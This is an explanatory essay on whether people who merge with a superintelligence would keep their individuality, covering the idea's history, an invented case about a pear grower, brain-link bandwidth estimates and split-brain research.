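# Would humans who merge with a superintelligence keep their individuality?

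## What merging would involve and what individuality consists of

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The proposed merger would connect a person's mind to such a system so that the two do some of their thinking together. The term "merging" covers every degree of connection. In a loose connection, the person uses the system's resources but keeps their own memory, goals and decisions. In the tightest, called absorption, the person and the system share memory, goals and decisions, and nothing stays private to the person.

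No human has merged with a superintelligence. The closest existing devices are brain-computer interfaces, which record from or stimulate the brain and exchange signals with a computer. Their users so far are mostly patients who have lost movement or speech. Claims about merged people therefore rest on argument or on extrapolation from brains, implants and present AI systems, which only partly resemble the imagined case. These claims are also hard to compare, because writers often have in mind different kinds of connection between a person and an AI, and different ideas of what an individual is.

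### Origins of the proposal

Early depictions of collective minds came from fiction. In his essay *We, Borg*, the futurist Anders Sandberg traces the theme to Olaf Stapledon's novels *Last and First Men* (1930) and *Star Maker* (1937). Stapledon's planetary minds were benevolent, and their members could take part in the common mind while remaining individuals. Later Western science fiction mostly portrayed such minds as terrifying, as with the Borg of *Star Trek*, who assimilate other species by force.

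Valentin Turchin and Cliff Joslyn set out a programme for merging people in October 1989, in Principia Cybernetica's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*. Their argument starts from what they called a metasystem transition, in which several systems combine and a new level of control emerges above them. Cells formed organisms this way, and people formed societies. The next step, they predicted, would physically integrate individual people into "human super-beings" whose members communicate through direct connections between their nervous systems. They thought that integration had to be voluntary and that the wish for immortality varies from person to person, so probably only a small part of humanity would integrate, while the rest lived on as "human plankton", unable to compete. Turchin and Joslyn insisted that integration preserve the "creative core" of each person, and they saw reconciling integration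 with freedom as the main challenge. Yet they thought the resulting persons might differ from present people as much as people differ from viruses.

The manifesto describes joining people to one another. Principia Cybernetica's *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)* (1993), written four years later by the same writers and Francis Heylighen, adds machines. It describes hybrids for which the border between brain and computer no longer matters, and leaves open whether the result would be one individual being or a society of beings. The answer matters a great deal to anyone considering merging, because a society would still have individual members.

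The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave machines a larger role. In David Pearce's summary of his scenario (*Humans and Intelligent Machines*, 2020), implants let people join their minds with artificial intelligence, researchers work out the brain's design by about the middle of the century, and people then scan and "upload" themselves into a more durable medium. Pearce contrasts this with a forecast he attributes to the mathematician I. J. Good and the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which software improves itself so fast that biological humans soon become irrelevant. Later advocates of merging have relied heavily on that contrast and present merging as the alternative to replacement.

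Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016. Tim Urban's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, an explainer on Wait But Why, described the company's mission as redefining "what future humans will be". Ashlee Vance's *The Merge*, a cover story for *LIFE*, recounts how Noland Arbaugh, a quadriplegic man from Arizona, became the first person to receive its implant in January 2024. Fine threads in Arbaugh's motor cortex pick up his intentions and let him move a cursor. Jason Ma's *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a professional gamer* (2024) reported that Musk's long-term goal is a closer symbiosis of humans and AI, which he hopes to reach by increasing how much information people can communicate at a time.

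Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has used the word "merge" more broadly. In 2017 Altman, in *The Merge*, argued that the process had already begun, since phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. It could continue through electrodes in the brain, he wrote, or simply through close friendship with a chatbot. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and gave a reason: two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so humans and AI had better form one team. Otherwise humanity might serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands control to a larger one.)

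Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which announced itself on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game developer Gabe Newell and others, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". The founders want to avoid implants in brain tissue. They told Core Memory, in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, that they would begin with ultrasound, which reaches deep into the brain, and with proteins that make the activity of neurons easier for ultrasound to detect. Most of this technology is not yet ready to be used in a medical device. The company plans to start with medical trials and expects its larger aim to take decades.

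The latest statements from Altman and Musk describe different futures for humans and AI. In June 2025 Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reported. On 1 May 2026 he posted that OpenAI wanted to build tools to augment people, not entities to replace them, which The Nation (2026) contrasted with his 2017 essay. The two positions are compatible if he means a loose connection, but much harder to reconcile if the merge ends in a single new kind of being. Musk told *The Economist* that AI could surpass the combined intelligence of humanity within about five years and that humans might no longer be in control within ten, according to Mint's *Elon Musk and Yuval Noah Harari's views on AI diverge*. He had long used the bootloader image as a warning, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence*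 (2026) reports that by October 2026 he thought humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still voiced concern about safety. Spreading superintelligence in this way would not require anyone to merge with it.

### Four motives

In most of the recent statements, the motive for merging is to keep up with AI. Parmy Olson's *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (2026) describes Musk's plan to raise production of Neuralink chips as an effort to help humans keep pace with superintelligent systems. Olson adds that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on such systems, wants to delay having children until a chip can augment their intelligence. The motive soon extends to keeping up with other people. D. Scott Phoenix told the audience at the TED 2026 conference that a colleague would get the technology first and that those who held out would eventually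 give in, as they did with the smartphone. His remark appeared in a Politico Magazine article, which the forum member caltrek reposted in *BCIs & Neurotechnology News and Discussions*. Keeping up doesn't require being absorbed into a superintelligence, since a fast tool that one person controls would be enough.

One motive for merging is safety. Teslarati quotes Musk as hoping that a high-bandwidth interface, one that carries a lot of information per second, "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". Strad, a recent graduate, explains the reasoning more fully in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The argument is that a separate superintelligence may pursue aims that harm people, but an AI that forms part of a person would have aims tied to that person's, so merging could prevent harm more reliably than programming could. The argument depends most on the claim that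 the AI's aims would be tied to the person's, which is also its weakest step. Safety requires more than a high-bandwidth connection, because influence can flow both ways and the connection doesn't by itself determine whether the machine's aims come to follow the person's or the reverse. Strad recognizes this problem and asks whether a connected person would have full control of the system at all.

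The oldest serious motive for merging was immortality. Turchin and Joslyn held that a human being is essentially a certain organisation of matter, which can survive a partial, perhaps even a complete, change of material. The 1993 text treats biological components as replaceable, since once nervous systems connect to machines and to each other, the death of any one component no longer means the death of the whole. But the component that dies is a person, and the survival of the whole helps her only if she somehow lives on in what remains, which needs a separate argument. Pearce raises a further doubt about uploading in particular, because he does not think a classical digital computer could support a unified conscious mind.

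Some people want to merge to become closer to others. Merge Labs says in its launch text, reprinted in Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs*, that it hopes to "deepen our connection with each other", and Sandberg writes of a long-standing human dream of total community. This closeness would require links between people, with the machine as a go-between, but could be achieved without a superintelligence. Of the four motives, this is the only one for which less privacy is part of the attraction.

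### Four parts of individuality

Individuality consists of four things: being a distinct subject of experience, remaining the same person over time, having a distinctive character, and governing oneself. In ordinary life they occur together, which is why one word covers all four, but in some real and imagined cases, some are present without the others.

A subject of experience is whoever has an experience. Suppose two sisters with linked brains bite into an apple and share a single experience of its taste, whereas two separate people would each have their own. It is an open question whether brains could do this. If they could, each sister might keep her own past, her own temperament and control of her own affairs, and lose only the boundary between her experience and her sister's.

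A person might not survive even if their experiences, character and independence all seem to continue. A machine could, for example, record every detail of a man's brain, destroy the brain in the process and build an exact replica of him. The replica would have experiences, share the man's memories and character, and run its own life. Anyone who thinks a person is a particular living body will conclude that the man is dead and that someone very like him has taken his place, while those who think a person continues through memory and character will conclude that he survived.

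Loss of character looks less dramatic. If a thousand people let the same assistant choose their words, clothes and opinions, they may become hard to tell apart, but each still feels her own toothache, remembers her own childhood and could decide to dress differently.

Self-government is the part of individuality that people already lose today. A court can give a guardian control of an old man's money, home and medical care, leaving him as stubborn as ever but with almost nothing to decide. Altman described a milder case in 2017, when he wrote that he had a very hard time resisting what the algorithms wanted him to do.

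A merger could therefore preserve one part of individuality while giving up another, and some advocates of merging accept that. Turchin and Joslyn insisted on preserving free will and survival but were content for human character to change beyond recognition.

### Five arrangements

The ways of connecting a person to a superintelligence differ in what happens to the person's memory, goals and decisions, and in whether the person can leave. Five arrangements cover most of what writers have proposed. Sandberg describes versions of the last three, mainly for groups of people, though he allows for AI members. The private extension is often called an exocortex, a hypothetical artificial system that works with the brain as closely as the brain's own parts work together.

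| Arrangement | Memory | Goals | Decisions | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the system through ordinary senses | Stays in the person's head; the system has only what the person tells it | The person's own | The person decides after hearing advice | The person stops asking |
| Private extension, such as an exocortex | Partly in the brain and partly in the extension, which serves nobody else | The person's own | The person decides, but the extension does much of the preparatory thinking | Possible, at the price of whatever the extension holds |
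| Link that the person joins and leaves at will | The person's own, plus a common store while the link is open | The person's own, plus common goals for the joint task | Joint during a session, the person's own outside it | Part of the design, though memories of the session may not survive it |
| Permanent link with some mental levels shared and others private | Common at the shared levels, closed to others at the private ones | Common and personal goals side by side | Joint on shared matters, the person's own on private ones | Hard, because the person's thinking comes to depend on the shared levels |
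| Absorption | One common store | One common set | One common process | No separate decision to leave remains possible |

An invented case illustrates the rows. Hanne grows pears with her brother, who wants to sell the orchard, but she does not. In the week before her father died, he told her something about her brother that she has never repeated.

At first Hanne consults the system as people consult chatbots now. She types in the accounts, and it forecasts frosts and prices and recommends a sale. She thinks about it for a fortnight and refuses. The system has no record of her father's words because she did not type them. All four parts of her individuality are intact. But even by typing to the system she could lose one part, self-government, if she began accepting its judgement in place of her own, which is called deference. Altman and Musk both count this stage as an early form of merging.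 Musk Wiki's *Merging with AI* quotes Musk telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024, "You're actually already a cyborg", in reference to computers and phones.

With a private extension, Hanne no longer looks things up. When she wonders about frost, the forecast comes to her much as a memory would. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) describes a more modest version. Bashkansky, a researcher who had just joined Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain signals into text, imagines a morning in 2027 when a headband sends her half-formed thoughts to an AI agent as instructions. She expects such an AI to feel like a "natural, joyful extension of you", though she has a stake in this forecast and calls it optimistic herself. The agent she imagines also acts on its own initiative, which makes it harder to see as a mere tool. While she makes coffee and briefly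 thinks of a lunch the next day, it decides that a chart needs updating and starts work. Hanne's extension might likewise begin drafting a contract of sale because the thought of selling had crossed her mind. She could still tear the contract up. After twenty years, however, much of what she knows about her own trees would be stored outside her brain, and she would forget it if the extension were removed.

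Suppose that Hanne, her brother and the system open a link for one evening. Sandberg expects that as bandwidth rises, people could share the chains of thought behind their decisions as well as the decisions themselves, so Hanne understands from within why her brother is tired of the place. They agree to sell in two years and close the link. Sandberg also warns that people who leave such a network may struggle to understand or remember what they thought as part of it. The next morning, Hanne may hold a conclusion whose reasons she cannot reconstruct. She governs herself again, but she has to decide whether to honour an agreement she only partly remembers making.

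In the fourth arrangement, the link is always open. Hanne, her brother and the system handle everything about the orchard at a shared level. Her grief, her friendships and her father's words stay at levels that nobody else can enter, so she still has a life of her own. Leaving would be difficult, though. In Sandberg's account, the closer forms of communication may make the link permanent because each member relies on the others for many mental processes. Hanne might keep the formal right to leave but find that she could no longer plan a harvest or follow an argument about money without her brother and the system.

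Absorption removes the private levels of Hanne's mind. Her father's words are now as available to the whole as the price of pears. The whole decides about the orchard, and Hanne has no vote. Her knowledge of the trees, and perhaps her dislike of selling, may still affect the outcome, as one memory among millions affects a person's choice. By definition, she no longer governs herself. The definition does not settle whether anyone still experiences taste and pain as Hanne did, or whether she survived as part of the whole or ended when the whole began.

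The five are ordered from loose to tight for convenience, but a real arrangement can be tight in one respect and loose in another. Arbaugh has electrodes beside his neurons, a closer physical connection than any chatbot user has, yet his memories, his aims and his choice of chess moves remain his own. A man without an implant who does whatever his phone advises has a looser connection but has given up most of his decisions. Sandberg notes that the members of a closely linked group could still differ in memories, values and personality, and he suspects that the change from many individuals to one collective being may be a matter of degree. The difficulty of leaving also varies independently. Someone who entrusts forty years of memory to a private extension may find it harder to leave than someone who joins a group for an hour a week.

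## How much information must pass between minds to join them

Two people can talk all day and still think separately, while the two hemispheres of one brain exchange far more information and think together. A link that joined a person tightly to a superintelligence would presumably have to be more like the connection between the hemispheres than like a conversation, but nobody has measured how much information it would have to carry.

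How much information must pass between minds depends on what kind it is. Speech carries messages, which one person composes and another interprets. The fibres between the brain's hemispheres also carry unfinished processing, such as competing guesses about what the eyes are seeing, long before there is anything to report. Musk hopes to increase how much people can communicate at a time, but this mainly concerns messages. Absorption, or the shared levels of a permanent link, would also require unfinished processing to cross.

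### How a brain and a device could grow together

In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Sotala and Valpola describe how two systems might come to share such processing. They propose attaching an exocortex to the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Their mechanism relies on biased competition, a model of attention that Desimone and Duncan published in 1995.

In this model, each area of the cortex responds mainly to its own primary input, which for a visual area comes ultimately from the eyes. The input often fits more than one interpretation. For example, a dim shape between two trees could be a dog or a stump. The interpretations compete, and signals from other areas decide which one wins. If the hearing areas are representing a bark, their signals support "dog", and "dog" wins in the visual area. The visual area then sends signals supporting "dog" to other areas. Because the areas influence one another,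 most of the cortex soon represents the same object or event, and the model defines attention as this agreement. If a stimulus is too weak to influence neighbouring areas, the person denies having seen it. If its influence spreads further but doesn't reach the regions that serve long-term memory, the person can report it immediately but soon forgets it, because a lasting memory requires activity across the whole cortex.

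An exocortex could take part in this competition if it followed the same rules and had enough connections for each side to sway the outcome in the other. Electrodes would carry signals between the cortex and the device, which at first would mean nothing to either. Over many repetitions, both would adjust to what the signals predict. For instance, a certain pattern from the device might tend to arrive when a dog is in view. That pattern would then act as evidence, pushing the cortex towards seeing an ambiguous shape as a dog, while the cortex's leaning pushed the device the same way, until both settled on the same content.

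Sotala and Valpola expect this learning to take at least days and more likely months or years, about as long as learning a new skill or recovering from a brain injury. Switching on a very fast link would therefore not merge anyone by itself. They also suspect that the result would not feel like anything, since people don't notice where in the brain their thinking happens. Memories already move from the hippocampus, where they first form, to the cortex without the person noticing.

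Sotala and Valpola cite several experiments as evidence that the cortex could adapt. When surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes to the hearing area of young animals, that area developed visual representations. Adults who receive images through a touch display on the tongue feel tickling at first and later something like sight. Mice born with a gene for an extra light-sensitive pigment gained a kind of colour vision that mice normally lack. Rats with electrodes in both the motor and the visual cortex learned to adjust their motor signals using feedback to the visual cortex, which Sotala and Valpola consider a first step towards an exocortex. These experiments make it plausible that a brain could learn to use a device's signals. They don't show a brain and a device settling on shared content, and Sotala and Valpola admit to glossing over many implementation details.

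A superintelligence adds a difficulty, because the exocortex works like cortex and a superintelligence may not. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider told Horgan she thought the whole neocortex might follow much the same algorithm, in which case understanding one small area would reveal a good deal about how to build an artificial neocortex. But she expected artificial general intelligence to do many tasks differently from people. The exocortex might then have to translate between the person and the superintelligence. The person would grow together with the exocortex, while the exocortex and the superintelligence exchanged something closer to messages. The person would have merged with a private device and would only be consulting the superintelligence, though very quickly.

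Sotala and Valpola describe three ways to join human minds. In one, engineers would wire two brains directly together, much as the two hemispheres of a brain are connected. Sotala and Valpola expect this to produce a mind with a single focus of attention, because brain tissue seems unable to support several conscious trains of thought at once. Cutting the wires would probably leave two minds again, neither with access to what the other knows.

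Alternatively, each person could first grow together with an exocortex, and the exocortices could then connect to each other. With a standard interface, people would only have to learn the system once, as they learn a language, and could then link to strangers immediately. People connected this way could pool their memories while still having several trains of thought. Designers could also make the connection looser by restricting the traffic between two exocortices, without changing either person's link to their own.

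The remaining route is to upload the brains first. If two brains ran as software on one computer, a connection between a neuron in one and a neuron in the other might be no different in kind from a connection within a single brain. Sotala and Valpola suspect that exocortices will arrive sooner than uploads.

### From conversation to total interconnection

Sandberg estimates that a link between minds would need to carry at least about 10 to 100 bits per second, the bandwidth of speech and body language, and at most about 10¹⁸ bits per second, enough to connect everything in the joined brains as densely as a single brain connects its own parts. The corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the hemispheres, has a theoretical bandwidth of about 10¹⁰ bits per second. He thinks making people truly parts of the same mind would likely require this much, which is at least a hundred million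 times the bandwidth of speech and body language.

Sandberg's figure of 10 billion bits per second for the corpus callosum falls between two totals calculated using newer measurements. Sotala and Valpola put the number of its fibres at 200 to 250 million. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) report in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that neurons convey about 2 bits with each spike, the brief electrical pulse most of them use to communicate. A neuron in the cortex typically fires a few times a second, so it transmits about 10 bits per second. At that rate, all the fibres together would carry 2 to 2.5 billion bits per second. If every fibre fired 50 times a second, as those of the optic nerve can under strong stimulation, the total would be ten times higher.

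All these figures describe capacity, and the useful traffic may be much smaller. Sandberg notes that only about 5% of the neurons in a set are active at any time, so engineers could probably compress the signals by a factor of ten to a hundred. That would reduce his 10 billion bits per second to between 100 million and 1 billion. When he wrote, in the 1990s, mobile networks carried at most about 10 million bits per second over short distances, and he suggested using lasers to carry more. Zheng and Meister now treat 100 million bits per second as an ordinary speed for home WiFi. The main obstacle is therefore now getting the signals into and out of living tissue, rather than carrying them between machines.

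### How far implants fall short

The corpus callosum has at least 200 million fibres. Sotala and Valpola think that joining minds would take a similar number of connections, "probably at least millions". The implant they cite, which let its user control a robotic hand by thought, had 96 electrodes. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, by the biomedical engineer Jiang (2026), cites a 2019 paper in which Neuralink described a platform with "thousands of channels". If an implant had 2,000 working channels, it would still need 500 times as many to provide even one million connections.

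An electrode is only roughly equivalent to a fibre, and the number of electrodes can also understate what a connection can do. Cochlear implants generally stimulate the hearing nerve through 16 to 22 electrodes, yet many recipients understand everyday speech without visual cues. Experience can evidently make up for a narrow channel when it carries a message in a familiar language. It's much less clear that a narrow channel could carry enough unfinished processing for two systems to think together.

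Measured bit rates suggest an even larger gap. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) reports 0.32 to 0.47 bits per second for people moving a pointer with a non-invasive interface, and 4.78 to 6.37 for the same tasks with a mouse. Implants do better, and Jiang describes language and control systems whose final output carries tens of bits per second. Sandberg's figure for the corpus callosum is several hundred million times that rate.

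| Link | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Non-invasive interface moving a pointer | 0.3–0.5 | *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* |
| Computer mouse | 4.8–6.4 | *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* |
| Speech and body language | 10–100 | Sandberg |
| Optic nerve of one eye | up to about 10⁸ | Zheng and Meister |
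| Corpus callosum | about 10¹⁰ | Sandberg |
| Total interconnection | about 10¹⁸ | Sandberg |

However, the table mixes different quantities. Jiang separates the raw signal that a device can record or stimulate, the brain states that a computer can distinguish in that signal, and the information that a person can use, confirm or express. The rates for the pointer and the mouse belong to the last group, while those for the nerves are raw capacities. A device may record a huge volume of neural data but recover only a slow stream of words, because the relevant activity is noisy and spread widely through the brain. The gap in channels, still about a hundred thousandfold, is therefore a better guide to how much hardware is missing.

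### What a centimetre of fibres can do

Joining minds may take fewer connections than the corpus callosum has. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop severe epileptic seizures, and one incomplete operation let researchers see how much of it the hemispheres need. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that the surgeon planned to cut all of it but stopped when an artery in the area became dangerously congested. About a centimetre remained at the back, in the splenium.

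*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared this patient, BT, with three patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely. Each hemisphere controls the opposite hand and sees the opposite side of the visual field, and in all four patients speech came from the left hemisphere. The tests could therefore present information to one hemisphere and require a response from either the same hemisphere or the other one. Patients whose hemispheres no longer communicate should succeed when the same hemisphere can respond and fail when the other one must.

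The team expected BT to manage only the visual tasks, because textbook anatomy assigns vision to the splenium and touch to fibres further forward, but he passed all the tasks. When an experimenter touched a finger on one of his hands, he identified the matching finger on the other in 10 of 10 trials. The three patients with complete cuts managed 3 of 8, 4 of 30 and 0 of 3, although all of them could locate touches on a single hand. BT also named 4 of 5 objects he held, unseen, in his left hand. One of the patients with complete cuts insisted she felt nothing in her left hand, even though she had accurately located touches with that hand in another test.

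Brain scans were consistent with the behaviour. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that patients who had some fibres left still showed widespread coordination between the hemispheres, even when only a centimetre of the splenium remained. Complete cuts severely disrupted this coordination. Michael Miller, a senior member of both teams, told Fernandez that "you need only a small bundle" of the roughly 250 million fibres.

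He did not say how many fibres the bundle contains. If it held one in a hundred of the corpus callosum's fibres, that would be 2 to 2.5 million, still consistent with Sotala and Valpola's "at least millions". At 10 bits per second each, they would carry 20 to 25 million bits per second, several hundred times less than Sandberg's figure. The case gives good reason to doubt that thinking together takes the full bandwidth of the corpus callosum, but it doesn't lower the requirement to what an implant with a few thousand channels could carry.

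It is also only one case, with few trials. The researchers tested BT about six years after his operation and think his brain had probably rerouted its signals by then, but they have no earlier tests for comparison. They also don't know what information crosses the remaining fibres. It might be abstract concepts more than raw sensations, which would matter for a merger because concepts may take less bandwidth.

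The result is hard to apply to mergers mainly because BT's hemispheres had already worked together for 22 years. The spared fibres preserved existing coordination, whereas a person and a superintelligence would have to develop it from nothing. People born without a corpus callosum are a more hopeful comparison. Bekir and colleagues note that they often show none of the usual signs of disconnection, probably because their brains organised themselves differently from the start. Growing up with an unusual connection seems to help greatly, but someone who merged with a machine as an adult would not have that advantage.

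### Ten bits per second

Another doubt concerns the human end of the link, because Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at only about 10 bits per second, whatever the task. They count the actions a person could take in a given time and calculate how much uncertainty the actual choice removes. For example, an expert typist produces two words a second, each about five characters long. English is so predictable that each character conveys only about one bit, which gives a total of about 10 bits per second. Differences in how hard the typist strikes the keys don't count, since they don't change the text.

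Finger speed does not seem to limit the rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one in 5.5 seconds means taking in about 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's results range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a fixed limit. By comparison, the light receptors of a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

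Several writers have used the estimate against Musk. Scientific American suggested that he would probably be disappointed even if he built the interface he wants. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported* calls telepathy with machines "a rather useless product" if people take in and put out information at about talking speed, whatever the medium. Zheng and Meister themselves suggested, half-jokingly according to Jiang, that typing through a Neuralink device with a huge number of channels might eventually be about as fast as a phone call.

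Paradromics' *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* disputes the assumption that 10 bits per second captures everything that matters. Paradromics makes implants, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but Jiang, who declares no competing interests, accepts part of the objection. The measurements all come from people using their ordinary bodies for fixed tasks, so they can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings. Jiang adds that reliably recovering even a slow stream of intentions may require recording far more neural data than the stream contains.

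Zheng and Meister had already answered some related objections. They argue that people who feel they see a whole scene in sharp detail are mistaken, since vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze. They also don't think the brain stores large amounts of visual information outside awareness. In their example, the visual system of a kitten raised among vertical stripes adapts to a narrower range of angles, but even if it adapts perfectly, the kitten has learned only about two bits.

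The estimate is a serious problem for anyone who wants to merge in order to communicate faster, but it is a weaker objection to merging itself. A typist's hemispheres exchange perhaps billions of bits per second while the typist produces ten, and that internal exchange makes them one mind. A high-bandwidth link might likewise make someone part of a larger mind without helping her choose words any faster.

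### Attention as a bottleneck

Even with a perfect link, a person might be unable to follow most of what the joined system was thinking. Jiang argues that deliberate choices, inner speech and conscious reports all pass through attention, working memory and a process that handles one item at a time. More electrodes would not remove these limits. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, mdserruya makes the same point, writing that "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo" because bonobos and humans have similar eyes, ears, hands and vocal tracts, and so roughly the same bandwidth, but different brains.

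Extra hardware may not remove the bottleneck either. Zheng told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a shortage of neural resources is not the reason people can do only one thing at a time. If the limit comes from how the brain is organised, adding artificial neurons organised the same way would not remove the limit.

Two conscious trains of thought in one brain would interfere with each other, partly because active neurons inhibit their neighbours. Sotala and Valpola suggest organising an exocortex differently, so that it could keep the trains apart while storing what each learned in a common memory. This would probably free the joined system from the bottleneck, but the extra trains of thought would run in the exocortex, and the biological brain would still follow one at a time. The human part might then remember conclusions without having followed the reasoning, much as Hanne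 did the morning after she and her brother closed their link. Schneider suggests that if microchips cannot support consciousness, then consciousness itself would also limit how far people could extend their minds.

Attention also protects people, because they use it to decide what to say. Jiang points out that a sensitive decoder could pick up a word that someone is only considering or deliberately suppressing, or an action that she prepares and then cancels. Such signals become her own statements only once she has recognised and approved them. Approval takes time, so a link that waits for it can't run much faster than she can make up her mind. A link could run faster by skipping approval. Sotala and Valpola's mechanism would have to skip it, because the two sides influence each other's guesses before the person has any view to approve.

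A fast link would make it hard for Hanne to share her knowledge of the orchard while keeping her father's words private. Sotala and Valpola describe the brain's memory as distributed across its connections, so no single region would hold only those words. She would need a filter that could recognise them, and the filter would then have access to them.

Other limits apply to information going into the brain. Sotala and Valpola suggest that people could learn rapidly by copying memories from another mind. Jiang doubts that this would work for physical skills, because a pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and sense of touch. Someone with different hands would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write facts and abstract concepts directly into a brain. These would matter more than piano technique to someone joining a superintelligence.

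### A much faster partner

A superintelligence might also think far faster than a brain, and the brain could not simply speed up to match. Jiang describes how mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume as they evolved, while their rhythms barely changed. Some long fibres may have become thicker and faster to make up for the greater distances. One explanation, which Jiang takes from the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, is that muscles work at similar speeds across mammals and the brain has to keep time with them. An implant wouldn't alter that timing.

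Suppose a machine completes a step of reasoning in a thousandth of a second and a person needs a full second. If every step requires both, the machine is idle 99.9% of the time. If the machine doesn't wait, it completes a thousand steps for each of the person's, and she contributes to very few of them. Anyone who joined to keep up with AI would be under pressure to stop making the machine wait.

Biased competition makes the problem worse, because support from another area matters only while the competition is still open. A fast machine could deliver its support to the cortex in time, but the cortex's support would often reach the machine after the machine's own competition had ended. So influence would flow mostly from the machine to the person, even if the link had equal bandwidth in both directions.

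Designers could reduce this imbalance by running the exocortex at the brain's pace and leaving the faster work to systems behind it. The person's contribution can also be important without being frequent. Jiang describes a skilled Rubik's cube solver who makes only a few high-level choices a second, while the hands, spinal cord and senses handle a far richer stream of adjustments. Hanne took a fortnight to decide not to sell the orchard, and her decision would still have been important if a machine had made a million frost forecasts in that time. Unlike a spinal cord, though, a superintelligence could form its own plans for the orchard, and might do so well before Hanne had finished thinking. The objection is therefore strongest against arrangements that need the person to contribute at every step, and weaker where she sets a goal and the machine has to wait for her to change it.

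### Connecting more than two

If a merger included many people, the bandwidth it needed would depend on who connected to whom. Sandberg compares several layouts. In one, every member connects directly to every other, and the total bandwidth grows with the square of the number of members. A thousand people would need 499,500 links, most of them idle most of the time. Keeping up with the others would also take time from each member's own work, so beyond a certain size, adding members would reduce how much the group achieved.

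Other layouts need fewer links. In a hypercube of 1,024 members, each would link to ten others, and a message passed from neighbour to neighbour would need at most ten steps. The whole group would need 5,120 links, about a hundredth of the number needed to connect everyone directly. In a hierarchy, coordinating members pass information between the rest, but those at the top can become a bottleneck. Sandberg also describes small, tightly linked groups that act as single members of larger ones and exchange mostly abstract conclusions, which keeps the traffic between groups low.

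A superintelligence would be an obvious choice for the centre of such a network, since it could handle traffic that would overwhelm a human coordinator. A thousand people would then need only one link each. They could all be deeply connected to the machine but hardly at all to one another. This layout would also let the superintelligence decide what each person learned about the others.

### Gradual or sudden

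If merging is a matter of degree, as Sandberg suspects, the borders between people would fade gradually as bandwidth rose. Biased competition suggests the process could be less smooth. A little extra support can change which competitor wins, so adding connections might make no difference until there were just enough for one system to change the outcome in the other. The two would then suddenly begin to agree. This change might come at different times for different kinds of content. A person might settle jointly with the machine on what she sees while still judging smells or making plans alone. Many small, sudden changes could therefore add up to a gradual merger.

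Bekir and colleagues propose a threshold to explain why BT did better than some earlier patients. Another patient, JKN, also kept only part of the splenium but showed some signs of disconnection. They suggest that his remaining piece may have been smaller than BT's, and too small for the brain to reorganise around it. But researchers probably tested JKN within a year of his operation and BT six years after his. Another patient with only the splenium left also had selective problems when tested within six months. Time to adapt could therefore explain the difference just as well as the number of fibres. Miller suspects that most of the reorganisation happens in the first year, and his team has begun following patients over time. According to Fernandez, the researchers have yet to establish whether unified consciousness is all or nothing and whether it needs a critical number of fibres.

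These patients also show only how a single mind stays unified or splits. A threshold for joining two minds could be much higher, since the two would start with no shared history and would have to learn each other's signals. If there is such a threshold, widening the link a little each year would not reliably keep someone below it. BT lost most of his corpus callosum without any loss of integration that the tests could detect, and someone adding connections might likewise notice very little until she and the machine were close to thinking as one.

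## Whether joined minds share one experience or keep several

Even if the link between Hanne and a superintelligence carried enough information for the two to think as one, the number of subjects of experience would still be unclear. Hanne might be the only one who felt anything, she and the machine might each have their own experiences, or a single new subject might have replaced them both. Researchers can't count subjects directly, so they have to infer the number from what people say and do and what happens in their brains. This is already hard with patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, and with a pair of twins whose brains grew together before birth.

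### Dividing a brain

The idea that one skull can hold two minds comes from early experiments by Gazzaniga, Sperry and colleagues on split-brain patients. When a picture appeared on the right, where the speaking left hemisphere could see it, the patient named it. When it appeared on the left, the patient claimed to have seen nothing, yet his left hand could pick out the matching object. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes one patient, Joe, who saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but had no idea why. In another experiment, researchers flashed a digit on Joe's left and taught him to play a guessing game with himself, in which he guessed aloud and his left hand pointed up or down until he said the right number.

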